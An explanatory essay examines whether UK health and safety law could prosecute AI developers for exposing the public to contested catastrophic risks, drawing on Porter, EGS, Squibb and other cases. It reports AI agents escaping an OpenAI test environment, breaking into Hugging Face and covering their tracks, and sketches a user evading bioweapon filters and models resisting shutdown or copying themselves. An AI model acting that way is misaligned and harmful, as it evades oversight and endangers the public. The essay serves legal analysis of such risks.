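# Showing that a contested catastrophic AI risk is real rather than fanciful

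## What is the question, and why does it arise before anyone is harmed?

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes it an offence for employers of every kind to expose members of the public to danger, even if nobody gets hurt. The danger must be real rather than fanciful or hypothetical, a limit the Court of Appeal applied in *R v Porter* (2008). That limit is hard to apply to the catastrophic risks that some experts attribute to the most advanced AI systems. The feared event would be enormous, but it has never happened, and specialists disagree about whether it could. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and what to do about them.

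### The risks in dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best-known ones. The same model can write software, draft a contract and explain a paper on virology, so its developer cannot foresee everything people will do with it, and its dangers are harder to list than those of a crane or a boiler. A catastrophic risk is the chance of one event causing mass death or very large damage. Legislators have to choose a threshold, and California's statute sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

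Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses a model to cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Rough gives the example of an engineered virus. Suppose someone with a little laboratory training wants to make one. The model's developer has added filters to block such requests, but the person finds a wording that gets past them. The model then corrects each mistake that would otherwise have ended the project, and the virus spreads. Rough notes that commercial systems tend to have such filters and that the filters can fail.

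Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions and that nobody can stop it in time. A small version of this happened in the summer of 2026. As Rough recounts, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation at OpenAI and got online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, and tried to cover their tracks. The catastrophic version extrapolates from such episodes. For example, a more capable system might get into the controls of a power grid and copy itself to machines that its operators cannot find.

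These scenarios differ legally because the developer in the virus case will blame the criminal who directly harmed the victims, while a developer that loses control of its own system has nobody else to blame.

### What section 3(1) demands

*Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 3* (1974) requires every employer to run its business so that, as far as reasonably practicable, the work does not expose people it doesn't employ to "risks to their health or safety". A parallel subsection covers some self-employed people.

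In *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator under the Act, sets out three requirements for section 3 to apply. An employer or self-employed person must owe the duty, someone who is not their employee must face a risk to health or safety, and the risk must come from the conduct of the undertaking, meaning the enterprise or business. Whether an activity forms part of the undertaking depends on the facts. HSE treats the employer's control over the conditions and place of work as very important, though not always decisive.

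Under section 3(1), a business commits an offence by exposing people to a risk, even if nobody is injured. The subsection imposes a general safety duty, which sets the result and leaves the employer to choose the means. HSE applies this to AI in the statement of its regulatory remit, which describes the legislation as "applicable regardless of the technology being used".

The duty is limited to what is "reasonably practicable", which means the employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An employer therefore cannot refuse a precaution merely because it is somewhat expensive.

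### Who has to prove what

The prosecution must first prove beyond reasonable doubt, the ordinary criminal standard, that the defendant exposed outsiders to a risk. Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), the defendant must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The defendant only has to prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The House of Lords confirmed this division of the burden of proof in *R v Chargot* (2008).

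Reversing the burden in a criminal case is unusual, and an MP, Mr Skeet, objected within months of the Act's passing. Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975) records that he asked the government to put the whole burden back on the prosecution. Harold Walker refused because defendants would already have had to consider, as part of their duty, what precautions were practicable. This reasoning fits AI developers fairly well, since a developer knows which tests it ran, which safeguards it turned down and what they would have cost, while a prosecutor starts with almost none of this information.

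The jurors must therefore acquit the developer if they cannot decide whether the risk exists, but they must convict if they are sure it exists and cannot decide whether better safeguards were affordable. So when a risk is contested, most of the dispute will be about whether it exists.

The prosecution must make the jury sure that there is a risk, and a risk is itself a matter of chance. Jurors can be certain that a loaded gun left in a playground is dangerous without being certain that a child will pick it up.

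### Before an accident and after one

*R v EGS Ltd* (2009), a Court of Appeal judgment, shows how much an accident helps the prosecution. EGS, a small company with one director, installed the components that opened a pair of heavy steel driveway gates electrically. The exit button was on the inner face of a pillar, and the gates, when closed, left a gap of 160 millimetres between gate and pillar. In April 2006 a nine-year-old boy visiting his grandparents leaned through the gap from outside and pressed the button. The gates swung, narrowing the gap to about 110 millimetres, and crushed him.

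The trial judge stopped the case on the section 3 charge because he thought the prosecution could not connect the company's conduct with the accident or show that the risk was foreseeable. The Court of Appeal reversed him. It held that causation is not an essential ingredient of the offence, so the prosecution did not have to prove that EGS had caused the death. A child could reach the button from outside and a child had died doing so, and those facts raised a case for the company to answer "without more".

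The court also described a risk as "a present potential danger", which exists whether or not anyone appreciates it. On that definition, gates that can crush a child are a risk from the day they start working, even if they have not yet hurt anyone. An inspector who came the day before the accident could have measured the gap, reached through it and felt the force of the gates. The prosecution would have had more to prove than it did after the accident, but simple measurements would have supplied most of the extra evidence.

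In a passage from Chargot that the Court of Appeal quoted, Lord Hope said that where someone has been injured at work, the facts speak for themselves. Where nobody has, he said, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer broke its duty, which will probably take more evidence than a bare assertion that a dangerous state of affairs existed.

For a frontier model, the prosecution would have to say which model it meant and what that model could do. It would also have to show who might get the model to do it, or how the model might come to do it unprompted, which safeguards would be bypassed, and what steps would then lead to people outside the company being harmed. Expert witnesses could contest each link, and there is no measurement that both sides accept.

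It would be absurd to wait for an injury to prove that the risk is real. A death at one gate can at least lead people to repair other gates, but a disaster that kills thousands provides evidence only once the harm the Act exists to prevent has happened. This is the argument for pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a dangerous activity before it has hurt anyone. It is also why the dispute among experts matters much more here than it would at an inquest, after a death has occurred.

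### Could section 3 already reach an AI developer?

As worded, the subsection covers a company that trains models in Britain and pays staff to do it. The company is an employer, its undertaking is training, testing and releasing models, and the public are people outside its employment. The subsection is not confined to machinery or to the employer's own premises, and HSE calls the scope of section 3 "very broad". Google DeepMind, an American-owned laboratory with its headquarters in London, is the obvious example.

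In a misuse case, the developer would still argue that the danger comes from the terrorist's conduct, not its own, and that it doesn't control what he does or where. The prosecution could partly answer this with EGS, where the company had a case to answer even though a nine-year-old boy pressed the button. But a court may well treat a child's curiosity differently from a terrorist's plan. Loss of control fits the statutory words more easily, especially where a developer's own agents do the damage during its tests.

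*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that most of the leading models are built by firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction.

HSE does not appear to have ever used section 3 against an AI developer over the danger a model poses to the public. Its published account of its AI work concentrates on AI in workplaces and work equipment, though HSE also claims a role wherever AI affects its task of protecting "people and places". It lists research, collaboration with other regulators, supervised trials and, for 2026/27, new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI, but no prosecution of a developer. This is consistent with its general practice of staying out of possible contractual disputes over finished work, such as home insulation, unless someone has died or been seriously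 injured.

Section 6 of the same Act requires those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work to ensure that these are safe. An older government written answer, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces, confirms that this covers AI and machine-learning software, and adds that suppliers must devise their own tests, sufficient to demonstrate safety. This is a real duty on developers, but it concerns software as workplace equipment, which is far removed from the case of a person growing a virus at home.

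### No general duty on AI developers

No UK statute places a duty equivalent to section 3 specifically on AI developers. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the companies that build the most powerful models. It made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, but as Rough records, the government has not introduced the regulation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers power to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly to address illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it by October 2026.

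Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests new models, but it is not a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that the institute's access to models depends on the companies' goodwill. The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, the first being that no one has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It proposes, among other things, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had described existing law as patchy and confused, said that it fails to reach the people who create AI systems, and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

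A narrower measure is further along. In October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece, reads the clause as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. She says the power would reach developers through infrastructure, since a model's developer may count as a critical supplier if an energy company relies on the model. The Bill was still in Parliament in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even on Smith's reading,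 powers to inspect companies and require tests would fall short of a duty not to expose the public to risk.

*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants common international standards before any dedicated UK law, and will pursue them through its 2027 presidency of the G20. On 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a UK-only AI law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his concern that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. So asking whether catastrophic AI risk would satisfy section 3 is mainly a way to test how a general safety duty on AI developers would work if Parliament enacted one.

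### Act now, or too uncertain?

One side argues that the risk from frontier models is already serious enough for the law to make developers act on it before there are casualties. The other argues that the risk is too uncertain, and too dependent on conjecture about future systems, to justify making anyone legally liable for it.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, moved towards the first position on 30 November 2026, when he told a parliamentary committee that humans must stay in control of AI. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) transcribes the passage he read out, in which the directors believe that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them, "though remain highly uncertain". The Institute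 also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is ample evidence for a government deciding what to put on the G20's agenda, but in a criminal court the defence would use the words "highly uncertain" to argue for reasonable doubt.

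Sceptics have also had official support. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* quotes a Lords committee's 2024 judgement that it was "almost certain existential risks will not manifest within three years", and highly likely that they would not within a decade. Existential risk means the extinction of humanity or something close to it, which is a much higher bar than 50 deaths, and the same committee accepted that powerful models carry credible security risks. Its forecast was also about when a disaster might happen, whereas the test under section 3 is whether a business is exposing people to a risk today. A gate that can crush a child exposes children to a risk even if no child has yet leaned through it.

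## When does British law count a risk as real?

The leading case on real and fanciful risks is about a three-year-old boy who jumped off playground steps. A developer charged with exposing the public to a risk of catastrophe would probably start its defence with that case.

### The jump at Hillgrove School

James Porter was the owner and headmaster of Hillgrove, a private school in Bangor, north Wales. Brick steps joined its two playgrounds. In July 2004 a pupil, Kian Williams, jumped from the fourth step while pretending to be Batman. The drop was about the height of a settee, according to the BBC's *Pupil death conviction is quashed*. He hurt his head, caught MRSA in hospital and died the next month. The head injury would not have killed him by itself, according to the law report in Estates Gazette.

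HSE prosecuted Porter under section 3(1) for exposing the boy to the risk of falling down the steps. It complained mainly about supervision. *Head ‘wrongly prosecuted for pupil death’* (Tes, 2007) reports that one teacher was watching 59 children, and that HSE relied on 1989 guidance that recommended one teacher for every 13 children in a private nursery school. The prosecution also said that the school could have put a gate on the steps before the accident, as it did afterwards. The jury convicted Porter, and he had to pay a fine and costs totalling £20,000, although the judge called his safety record "enviable".

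A health and safety expert had told the jury that insignificant risks, such as those of routine activities, could be ignored. In 30 years he had never known such well-built outdoor steps to be examined under the Act. He saw nothing wrong with how or where the school had built them, and concluded that they created no foreseeable risk. David Ball, a professor of risk management who gave evidence for the defence, told Tes that the 1989 ratio served general educational goals and was not meant to apply at every moment of the day.

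The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in May 2008. Lord Justice Moses said in *Regina v Porter* that no objective test separates real risks from hypothetical ones in every case. But he did not think it enough to leave the distinction to the jury's good sense, because most cases have important factors that a jury must consider. He gave most weight to the absence of any previous accident "in circumstances which occur day after day". The steps had been in use since 1984, and children had gone up and down them unsupervised countless times. There had been no accidents elsewhere in the playgrounds either, which were full of walls and other places to jump from.

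There was also nothing wrong with the steps, and the prosecution did not suggest a better way to build them. No governor, parent or teacher had raised a concern about them. Young children also slip, trip and jump off things as part of everyday life. This matters because, as *In court analysis clearing the risk hurdle* (Bridges, 2008) explains, the closer a risk is to those people meet every day, the less likely it is that the defendant created it.

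Moses said of the factors that "none of them is determinative", but together they persuaded the court that the school had not exposed Kian to a real risk. The court therefore did not have to decide whether more teachers or a gate would have been reasonable precautions. It thought the trial judge was right to let the case continue after the prosecution's evidence but should have stopped it after the defence's. This suggests that the evidence about the steps and their long record made the difference.

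### Legionella, a dumper truck and a driveway

Fifteen years earlier, the same court took a broad view of what counts as a risk. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers on one of the museum's buildings. Nobody had fallen ill, and the trustees argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. Lord Justice Steyn held that the possibility of danger was enough. He said that requiring actual danger would mean the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act (quoted in XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*).

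This is the most useful of these cases for prosecuting an AI developer, because it is the only one in which nobody was hurt. However, the inspectors had found a bacterium already known to cause a particular disease. A prosecutor who alleged that a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen would first have to show that the model had that ability.

*R v Chargot* (2008) began with the death of Shaun Riley in January 2003, when his dumper truck overturned and its load buried him. Nobody saw the accident, and its cause remained unknown. In *Proving it in reverse*, Horlock and Snarr describe the issue as whether the prosecution had only to prove a risk of injury or had to identify the particular acts or omissions that broke the duty. The House of Lords decided that the prosecution did not have to identify them.

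In paragraph 27, Lord Hope limited the duty to "material" risks, not "trivial or fanciful" ones. He approved *Porter*, though he called it exceptional. In paragraph 22, he asked for more evidence in cases without an injury, and added that even an injury might not be enough on its own.

To prove that a risk is material, the prosecution only has to show that it is neither trivial nor fanciful. Lord Hope also described a material risk as one that any reasonable person would notice and take precautions against, and the trial judge in *R v EGS* treated this as a definition when he stopped the case about the driveway gates. The Court of Appeal said he was wrong (paragraphs 23 to 28). Asking what a reasonable person would do may help a jury decide whether a risk is material, but the prosecution doesn't have to prove that a reasonable person would have noticed the risk and taken precautions, or that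 anyone could have foreseen it. The company's director had seen the gap beside the gate and did "not pick it up as a potential hazard", but that didn't affect whether it was one. The trial judge's definition would make a prosecution over catastrophic AI risk almost impossible, since plenty of reasonable people don't accept that the risk exists.

A developer could win by showing that sensible people disagree about the danger only if that disagreement left the jury unsure that the danger was more than fanciful.

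### Foreseeability comes back

In 2011 two companies asked the Court of Appeal to reconsider. An employee of Tangerine Confectionery had died while trying to unblock a sweet-making machine. An agency worker for Veolia, a waste company, was picking litter beside a dual carriageway when a lorry hit the van following him, and the van killed him. The trial courts had fined Tangerine £300,000 and Veolia £225,000.

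Tangerine argued that it could not have foreseen an employee's inexplicable decision to enter the machine without isolating it. Veolia blamed a member of the public's bad driving, which it did not control. The court dismissed both appeals but accepted that a recent Supreme Court decision in a civil case had made foreseeability relevant to whether a risk exists. Veal's *Controlled risks* quotes Lord Justice Hughes as saying that the foreseeability "of some danger or injury is part of the enquiry".

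The concession was small, and McManus and Balysz (2011), in *Sweet tangerine*, doubt that it will make a practical difference in most cases. They explain that only the general risk has to be foreseeable, such as a machine crushing an employee, and not the way the accident happened. Hughes also said that employers must "think deliberately about things which are not obvious". *Evidential stage*, HSE's guidance for officials approving prosecutions, tells them to consider whether "some danger or injury" was foreseeable, but says that the prosecution need not prove that an accident was foreseeable.

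Applied to a frontier model, this means that a developer would only have to be able to foresee people using the model to make biological weapons, not the wording that gets past its filters or which virus somebody asks about. A developer that tests its models for this kind of misuse would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen it.

Veolia's appeal is also relevant to misuse. As Veal puts it, the risk of a vehicle hitting a worker beside a dual carriageway was attributable to the company's work, regardless of who drove badly. A prosecutor could argue the same about a company that gives the public a powerful model knowing that some users will be malicious. But any busy road will have careless drivers, whereas people who want to commit mass murder and are interested in virology are very rare, and they act deliberately.

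### A Porter defence that failed

*Porter* gave defendants hope that they could escape liability by calling a risk ordinary. *Judges, courts, the legal profession and public risk*, a paper for the government's Risk and Regulation Advisory Council, quotes Porter's barristers as saying that the decision had "expanded the law" to cover the conditions of daily life. The Court of Appeal took a narrower view in *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015).

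After the attack on Glasgow Airport in 2007, airports had to keep the public's vehicles 30 metres from their terminals where practicable. Luton Airport's passenger drop-off area therefore moved, and people now had to walk across an access road. C-T Aviation, a small design company, designed the new crossing when it redesigned the roads and footpaths outside the terminal. In May 2009 a lorry that had stopped at the crossing pulled away and killed Mary Whiting, who was 79. The driver said she had been in his blind spot. A jury acquitted him of causing death by careless driving, but another jury later convicted C-T Aviation.

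The crossing was 2 metres wide, but the rules for zebra crossings on public roads require at least 2.4 metres. It had no give-way lines to hold lorries back. The gap in the guard rails was much wider than the crossing, so pedestrians could step out where a lorry driver might not see them.

The company, relying on *Porter*, argued that society tolerates the danger of crossing a road and that nothing made this road worse than others. The court replied that *Porter* had not changed the statutory test and that its facts were very different, since the steps in that case were unremarkable and had been there for years without incident. The jury had to decide whether this crossing, with its particular features, exposed people to a material risk. The court also saw "considerable force" in the prosecution's warning that comparisons with less safe places could lead to a "race to the bottom". The judge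 had been right to let the jury decide, even though the prosecution's own experts disagreed on various points.

In Pump Court's *Risk not want not* (2015), the barrister Austin Stoton complained that *Porter* had laid down no legal principle and that the new decision had not clarified matters, except perhaps to suggest that a risk in a school differs from one at an airport. His complaint is fair, because Moses listed factors without saying how much each should count, and later courts have stressed that juries decide what is material. Neither a developer's lawyers nor the prosecution could safely predict whether a judge would throw the case out or a jury would convict.

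### What does a clean record prove about a model?

No AI model has caused a catastrophe, and the defence would stress this. In *Porter*, the absence of earlier injuries was powerful evidence because the record was long and the conditions hardly changed. A school year has about 190 days, so by 2004 the steps had been in use for roughly 3,800 school days. If the chance of an injury had been 1 in 1,000 each day, the probability of no injury in that time would have been only about 2%.

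The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for a frontier model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack in its first year. It then has a 99% chance of getting through that year without contributing to one, compared with 100% for a perfectly safe model, so a clean year does little to distinguish the two. By the time a longer record has built up, the developer will probably have replaced the model with a more capable one.

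Similarly, the defence in the Luton case relied on the fact that the access road had had a crossing for many years without incident. But the crossing had been in its new position for only about three months when Mrs Whiting died there.

The developer has a better argument. Enormous numbers of people use these models, and if the models made mass murder much easier, one might expect at least one serious attempt by now. This is good evidence against a large and immediate danger. It is weaker evidence against a rare one, because that depends on how many capable and malicious people have tried, and ordinary use doesn't show that. The defence could then say that the prosecution is relying on criminals it can't show exist. I think most jurors would want some evidence about such people before convicting.

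Moses also looked beyond the steps to the rest of the playground. A prosecutor could similarly cite incidents involving other models, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That would be some evidence that agents can escape a test and attack outsiders. The defence would answer that nobody was physically hurt and that a different developer's model may behave differently. Section 3 covers only risks to health or safety, so financial damage alone would not count, even if it exceeded the billion-dollar threshold in California's definition.

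### Is the model well built?

The steps were soundly built, which helped Porter because dangerous steps are usually badly built. This factor applies fairly well to loss of control. If a developer's agents keep getting out of their test environment, there is a fault in the environment or the agents, and an expert can identify it.

This comparison can mislead in cases of misuse. A model that explains virology accurately and patiently is working as its developer intended, and those same qualities would make it useful to a poisoner. It is better to compare the safeguards around the model. At Luton the prosecution could name simple features that would have made the crossing safer, whereas in *Porter* it had no criticism of the steps. A prosecutor would therefore want to show that a particular filter failed in tests and that a better one was available.

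Showing that its safeguards were as good as anyone's would do little to help the developer on the question of risk. In *EGS*, the Court of Appeal found a case to answer even though a senior figure in the gate industry agreed that installers commonly put exit buttons on the inside of the pillar, and an HSE specialist accepted that no standard forbade it.

It would also not be enough for the developer to say that no filter can stop every determined user. According to New Law Journal's *Tort* (2008), a digest of *Porter*, the fact that an accident was unavoidable is mainly relevant to what precautions were reasonably practicable, which the defendant has to prove. A better argument would be that a broken filter is dangerous only if the model behind it can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a weapon.

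### People have raised concerns

Nobody had complained about the steps at Hillgrove, but people have warned about frontier models, and some of them are potential defendants. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute have since warned the Prime Minister that AI capabilities could grow faster than humans' ability to control them.

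This is the *Porter* factor most likely to help the prosecution. After *Tangerine*, published warnings are evidence that some danger was foreseeable. A developer that has publicly called the risk serious will also find it harder to call it fanciful in court.

But the teachers and parents in *Porter* would have been complaining about a particular flight of steps. Most public warnings about AI concern future systems or the technology as a whole, and the Institute's directors called their view "highly uncertain". A jury has to consider the model in the indictment, so a developer's test results for that model would be much stronger evidence than any warning its chief executive signed in 2023.

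The defence could add that a careful company writes down remote dangers in order to rule them out, so listing a danger does not concede that it is real. WorkNest's *Running a school is a risky business* notes that Porter's own risk assessment had not identified the steps as a risk, and that the court did not criticise the assessment. It would be perverse if a developer were worse off for having looked harder. It is more sensible to look at the document's conclusion. "We tested for this and found nothing" helps the developer, while "we could not rule this out" leaves the question open.

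### Is it an everyday risk?

Engineered pandemics and AI takeovers of power grids are not part of everyday life, so on its face the everyday-life factor does not help a developer.

Textbooks, scientific papers and search engines already give dangerous people a great deal of information, so a developer could make a subtler version of the argument. If its model adds nothing to what they could find anyway, the developer has not exposed the public to a new risk, just as Porter did not create the risk of children jumping. C-T Aviation made a similar argument about roads, but the Court of Appeal doubted that similar risks elsewhere could be a complete answer. The prosecution in that case could point to a gap in the railings and missing lines on the road. Against an AI developer, it would need to identify what the model adds, such as correcting mistakes that would otherwise have defeated an amateur,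 and the outcome of a misuse case would probably depend on this.

Suppose the prosecution in a loss-of-control case had evidence that a model searched for ways around attempts to stop it. The developer would not help its defence much by pointing out that all software goes wrong sometimes, because ordinary faulty software does not behave this way.

### Does the size of the disaster matter?

The prosecution would want to emphasise how many people could die, but the factors listed in *Porter* do not include this. The defence could also quote Lord Hobhouse in *Tomlinson v Congleton* (2003), a civil case about a man who broke his neck diving into shallow water at a country park. *Judges, courts, the legal profession and public risk* records Lord Hobhouse's criticism of the "elementary error of confusing the seriousness of the outcome with the degree of risk". Drowning is always serious, but the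 risk of it was very low among the park's 160,000 visitors a year.

Hughes treated the gravity of a possible injury as one factor in deciding which precautions are reasonably practicable. That question arises only after the prosecution has proved a material risk. The prospect of thousands of deaths would then justify very expensive safeguards.

The severity of the harm may still affect whether a risk is material, because a material risk must be neither trivial nor fanciful. A danger of mass death is hard to call trivial unless its probability is minute. Whether it is fanciful depends on how it could happen and how likely that is, and *Porter* sets no minimum probability for a real risk.

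## How unlikely can a disaster be and still count as a material risk?

No British court has set a minimum probability for a material risk. Judges have put numbers on particular risks, mostly when deciding the size of a fine, and HSE has published its own limits. But some of these numbers are chances over a lifetime, some are chances per year, and one is a percentage of another risk, so a lawyer who quoted them without their units could make almost any AI risk look negligible or intolerable.

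### A very small chance can be material

In 2012 Squibb Group, a demolition company, worked on the refurbishment of a school in east London. It relied on the main contractor's assurance that no asbestos was left in its areas. Squibb's workers had already knocked down parts of the building that contained asbestos when a Squibb employee found a large clump of it above a suspended ceiling.

In *R v. Squibb Group Ltd*, the courts had to work from an estimate of the risk because asbestos diseases take decades to appear. Squibb's expert calculated that if 100,000 people inhaled as much asbestos as the company's workers had, about 90 would die from the exposure. Lord Justice Leggatt (2019) compared this with smoking, which kills about 20,000 in 100,000, and with 40 years of construction work, which kills 500 to 600. He called the likelihood of one of Squibb's employees dying "on any view extremely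 small".

The Court of Appeal still upheld the conviction. In the same judgment, Leggatt agreed that Squibb's culpability was high because it had seriously failed to address "a material risk to the health of its employees". He therefore treated a chance of about 1 in 1,100 as both extremely small and material.

Squibb never disputed that it had exposed people to a risk. It argued only that it had done everything reasonably practicable, so the case doesn't establish that a risk of 1 in 1,100 is enough. The jury convicted it of failing its own employees but acquitted it of the section 3 charge, which covered everyone else, including the school's staff and children. The work took place in the holidays and behind plastic sheeting, so other people probably inhaled much less dust, and the jury could reasonably have decided that Squibb had done enough to protect them. The acquittal therefore doesn't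 show that their smaller risk was immaterial.

Exolum, which runs Britain's main network of fuel pipelines, denied that there was a material risk. In *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive*, Lady Justice Andrews (2024) describes how thieves drilled into one of its pipes in 2016 and Exolum sealed the hole with a temporary clamp. In March 2018 a resident smelled fuel, and tests found fuel in the groundwater. Exolum sent contractors to dig down to the clamp while the pipe was carrying petrol at about 55 times atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, petrol would have shot out of a hole at around 250 miles an hour.

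The clamp turned out to be dripping like a tap, and nobody was hurt. Exolum argued that the danger was only hypothetical because there was no jet of petrol and nothing to ignite it. In their joint report, the experts had said that, given the precautions and the leak's actual size, the workers had not faced a material risk. One of the prosecution's experts explained that nobody could have known the leak's size until the clamp was visible, and that the seal could have got worse while the workers were uncovering it. Andrews agreed that there was a case to answer and called it "pure chance" that the leak was not larger.

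The experts in *Exolum* could explain how such a seal might fail and what would follow, and the 2016 break-in had produced a fountain of fuel 30 feet high, so nobody needed to estimate how often such seals fail. A prosecutor in an AI case could likewise try to prove a material risk by explaining how the harm would happen, without giving a probability. But the later steps in an AI catastrophe would be much more open to dispute than the behaviour of petrol escaping under pressure, which engineers already understood.

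### What judges call a low likelihood

After a conviction, the judge follows a sentencing guideline and assesses the seriousness of the possible harm separately from its likelihood, which is rated high, medium or low. The "low" category makes sense only if companies can be guilty of exposing people to unlikely harms.

The trial judge had treated the likelihood of death in Squibb's case as medium. The Court of Appeal changed this to low and cut the fine from £400,000 to £190,000. Leggatt said that the likelihood of a fatal disease was "a scientific question", which a judge should not answer by "supposition, impression or imagination". He accepted that the expert's estimate was very rough, with a wide margin of error. But the prosecution had offered no estimate, and he thought the rational course was to rely on the best evidence the court had.

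An AI developer would therefore struggle to exclude an estimate merely because it was rough, but it could still challenge where the estimate came from. Squibb's expert used published statistics about people exposed to asbestos, but no one has comparable statistics about people exposed to engineered pandemics.

Within two months, the same court had to classify another small probability. Faltec, a car-parts manufacturer, had allowed legionella bacteria to spread from a cooling tower. Green and Tremayne (2020), in *Assessing 'Likelihood of Harm'*, report that about 5,000 people nearby may have been exposed over eight months. Five fell ill and none died. According to expert evidence, between zero and 4 in 10,000 exposed people would die in such an outbreak. Faltec had pleaded guilty, so the court had to decide only how likely death or very serious illness had been. The sentencing judge had rated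 the likelihood as high and Faltec argued that it was low, but the Court of Appeal chose medium.

Faltec's maximum of 4 in 10,000 is 40 in 100,000, less than half of Squibb's figure, yet it received the higher label. The court noted that survivors could suffer organ failure or septic shock, and that the area was densely populated. Among 5,000 people, a 4-in-10,000 chance means two deaths on average. The number of people in danger therefore seems to have influenced the court's view of likelihood, although the guideline considers the number exposed separately. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019), the court also warned against treating the analysis in *Squibb* as a rule and said that judges must decide likelihood to the criminal standard of proof.

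Where there are no statistics, judges look at the machinery and its history. In *Tata Steel*, one of the cases that Green and Tremayne discuss, workers had used a lathe for 150,000 hours without an accident, which counted strongly against finding a high likelihood of harm. In *Diamond Box*, seven years without an accident did not help the company, because staff regularly worked near a large machine with its safety system bypassed. The judge in Exolum's case chose medium likelihood after hearing the experts, and the Court of Appeal agreed, though it cut the total fine from £2.3 million to £1.5 million. A finding of low or medium likelihood can reduce the fine but does not overturn the conviction.

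### A percentage of what?

The smallest number comes from a civil claim over asbestos. Elaine Johnstone worked in a garage's office from 1982 to 1989, across the yard from a mechanic who used compressed air to blow asbestos dust out of brakes and clutches. In 2019 she died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and her husband sued the garage. Nobody can tell which fibres cause a particular case of this disease, so the law holds a negligent employer liable if it materially increased the victim's risk. The trial judge found an increase of 0.1% or less, ruled it immaterial and dismissed the claim. Coulson, Davies and Zacaroli (2025), in *Alexander Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage (Newbury) Limited*, dismissed the appeal.

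The 0.1% was the increase in Mrs Johnstone's risk compared with the risk she already faced from other sources, not her chance of dying. The garage's expert estimated that her work there had given her a 0.022 in 100,000 chance of a fatal mesothelioma, or about 1 in 4.5 million. He originally put her background risk at about 50 in 100,000. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an increase of 0.044%.

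Her husband's lawyers accepted that an increase of 0.1%, if correct, was immaterial. They wanted the court to compare the amounts of asbestos, which gave an increase of between 2% and 4.3%. The garage did not argue on appeal that this would be too small, so the judges did not have to say where between 0.1% and 2% an increase becomes material. They also quoted an earlier Supreme Court judgment expressing doubt that anyone could ever define a negligible amount numerically.

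The expert's estimate was extremely uncertain. It came from a model built on exposures 100 to 1,000 times higher than Mrs Johnstone's, and his highest arguable figure was more than 300 times his lowest. The trial judge still used the estimate, with caution, and the Court of Appeal said he was entitled to.

The garage also argued that any risk below 1 in 100,000 was medically insignificant, whatever her background risk. Coulson and colleagues rejected this. They imagined a worker with a background risk of 0.1 in 100,000 whose employer adds another 0.9. The total risk is only 1 in 100,000, but the employer is responsible for 90% of it.

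This reasoning does not transfer directly to section 3. The judges in *Johnstone* were deciding who should pay for an illness that had already happened, while a prosecutor under section 3 does not have to prove that anyone was harmed. But a developer accused of enabling misuse might make the same comparison and argue that its model adds only a small percentage to the existing danger of bioterrorism. Whether that increase is material depends on how large the existing danger is. Suppose that, without the model, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. A model that increases this chance by 1% adds one death a year on average, and an inspector would be unlikely to ignore a factory that was expected to kill a member of the public every year.

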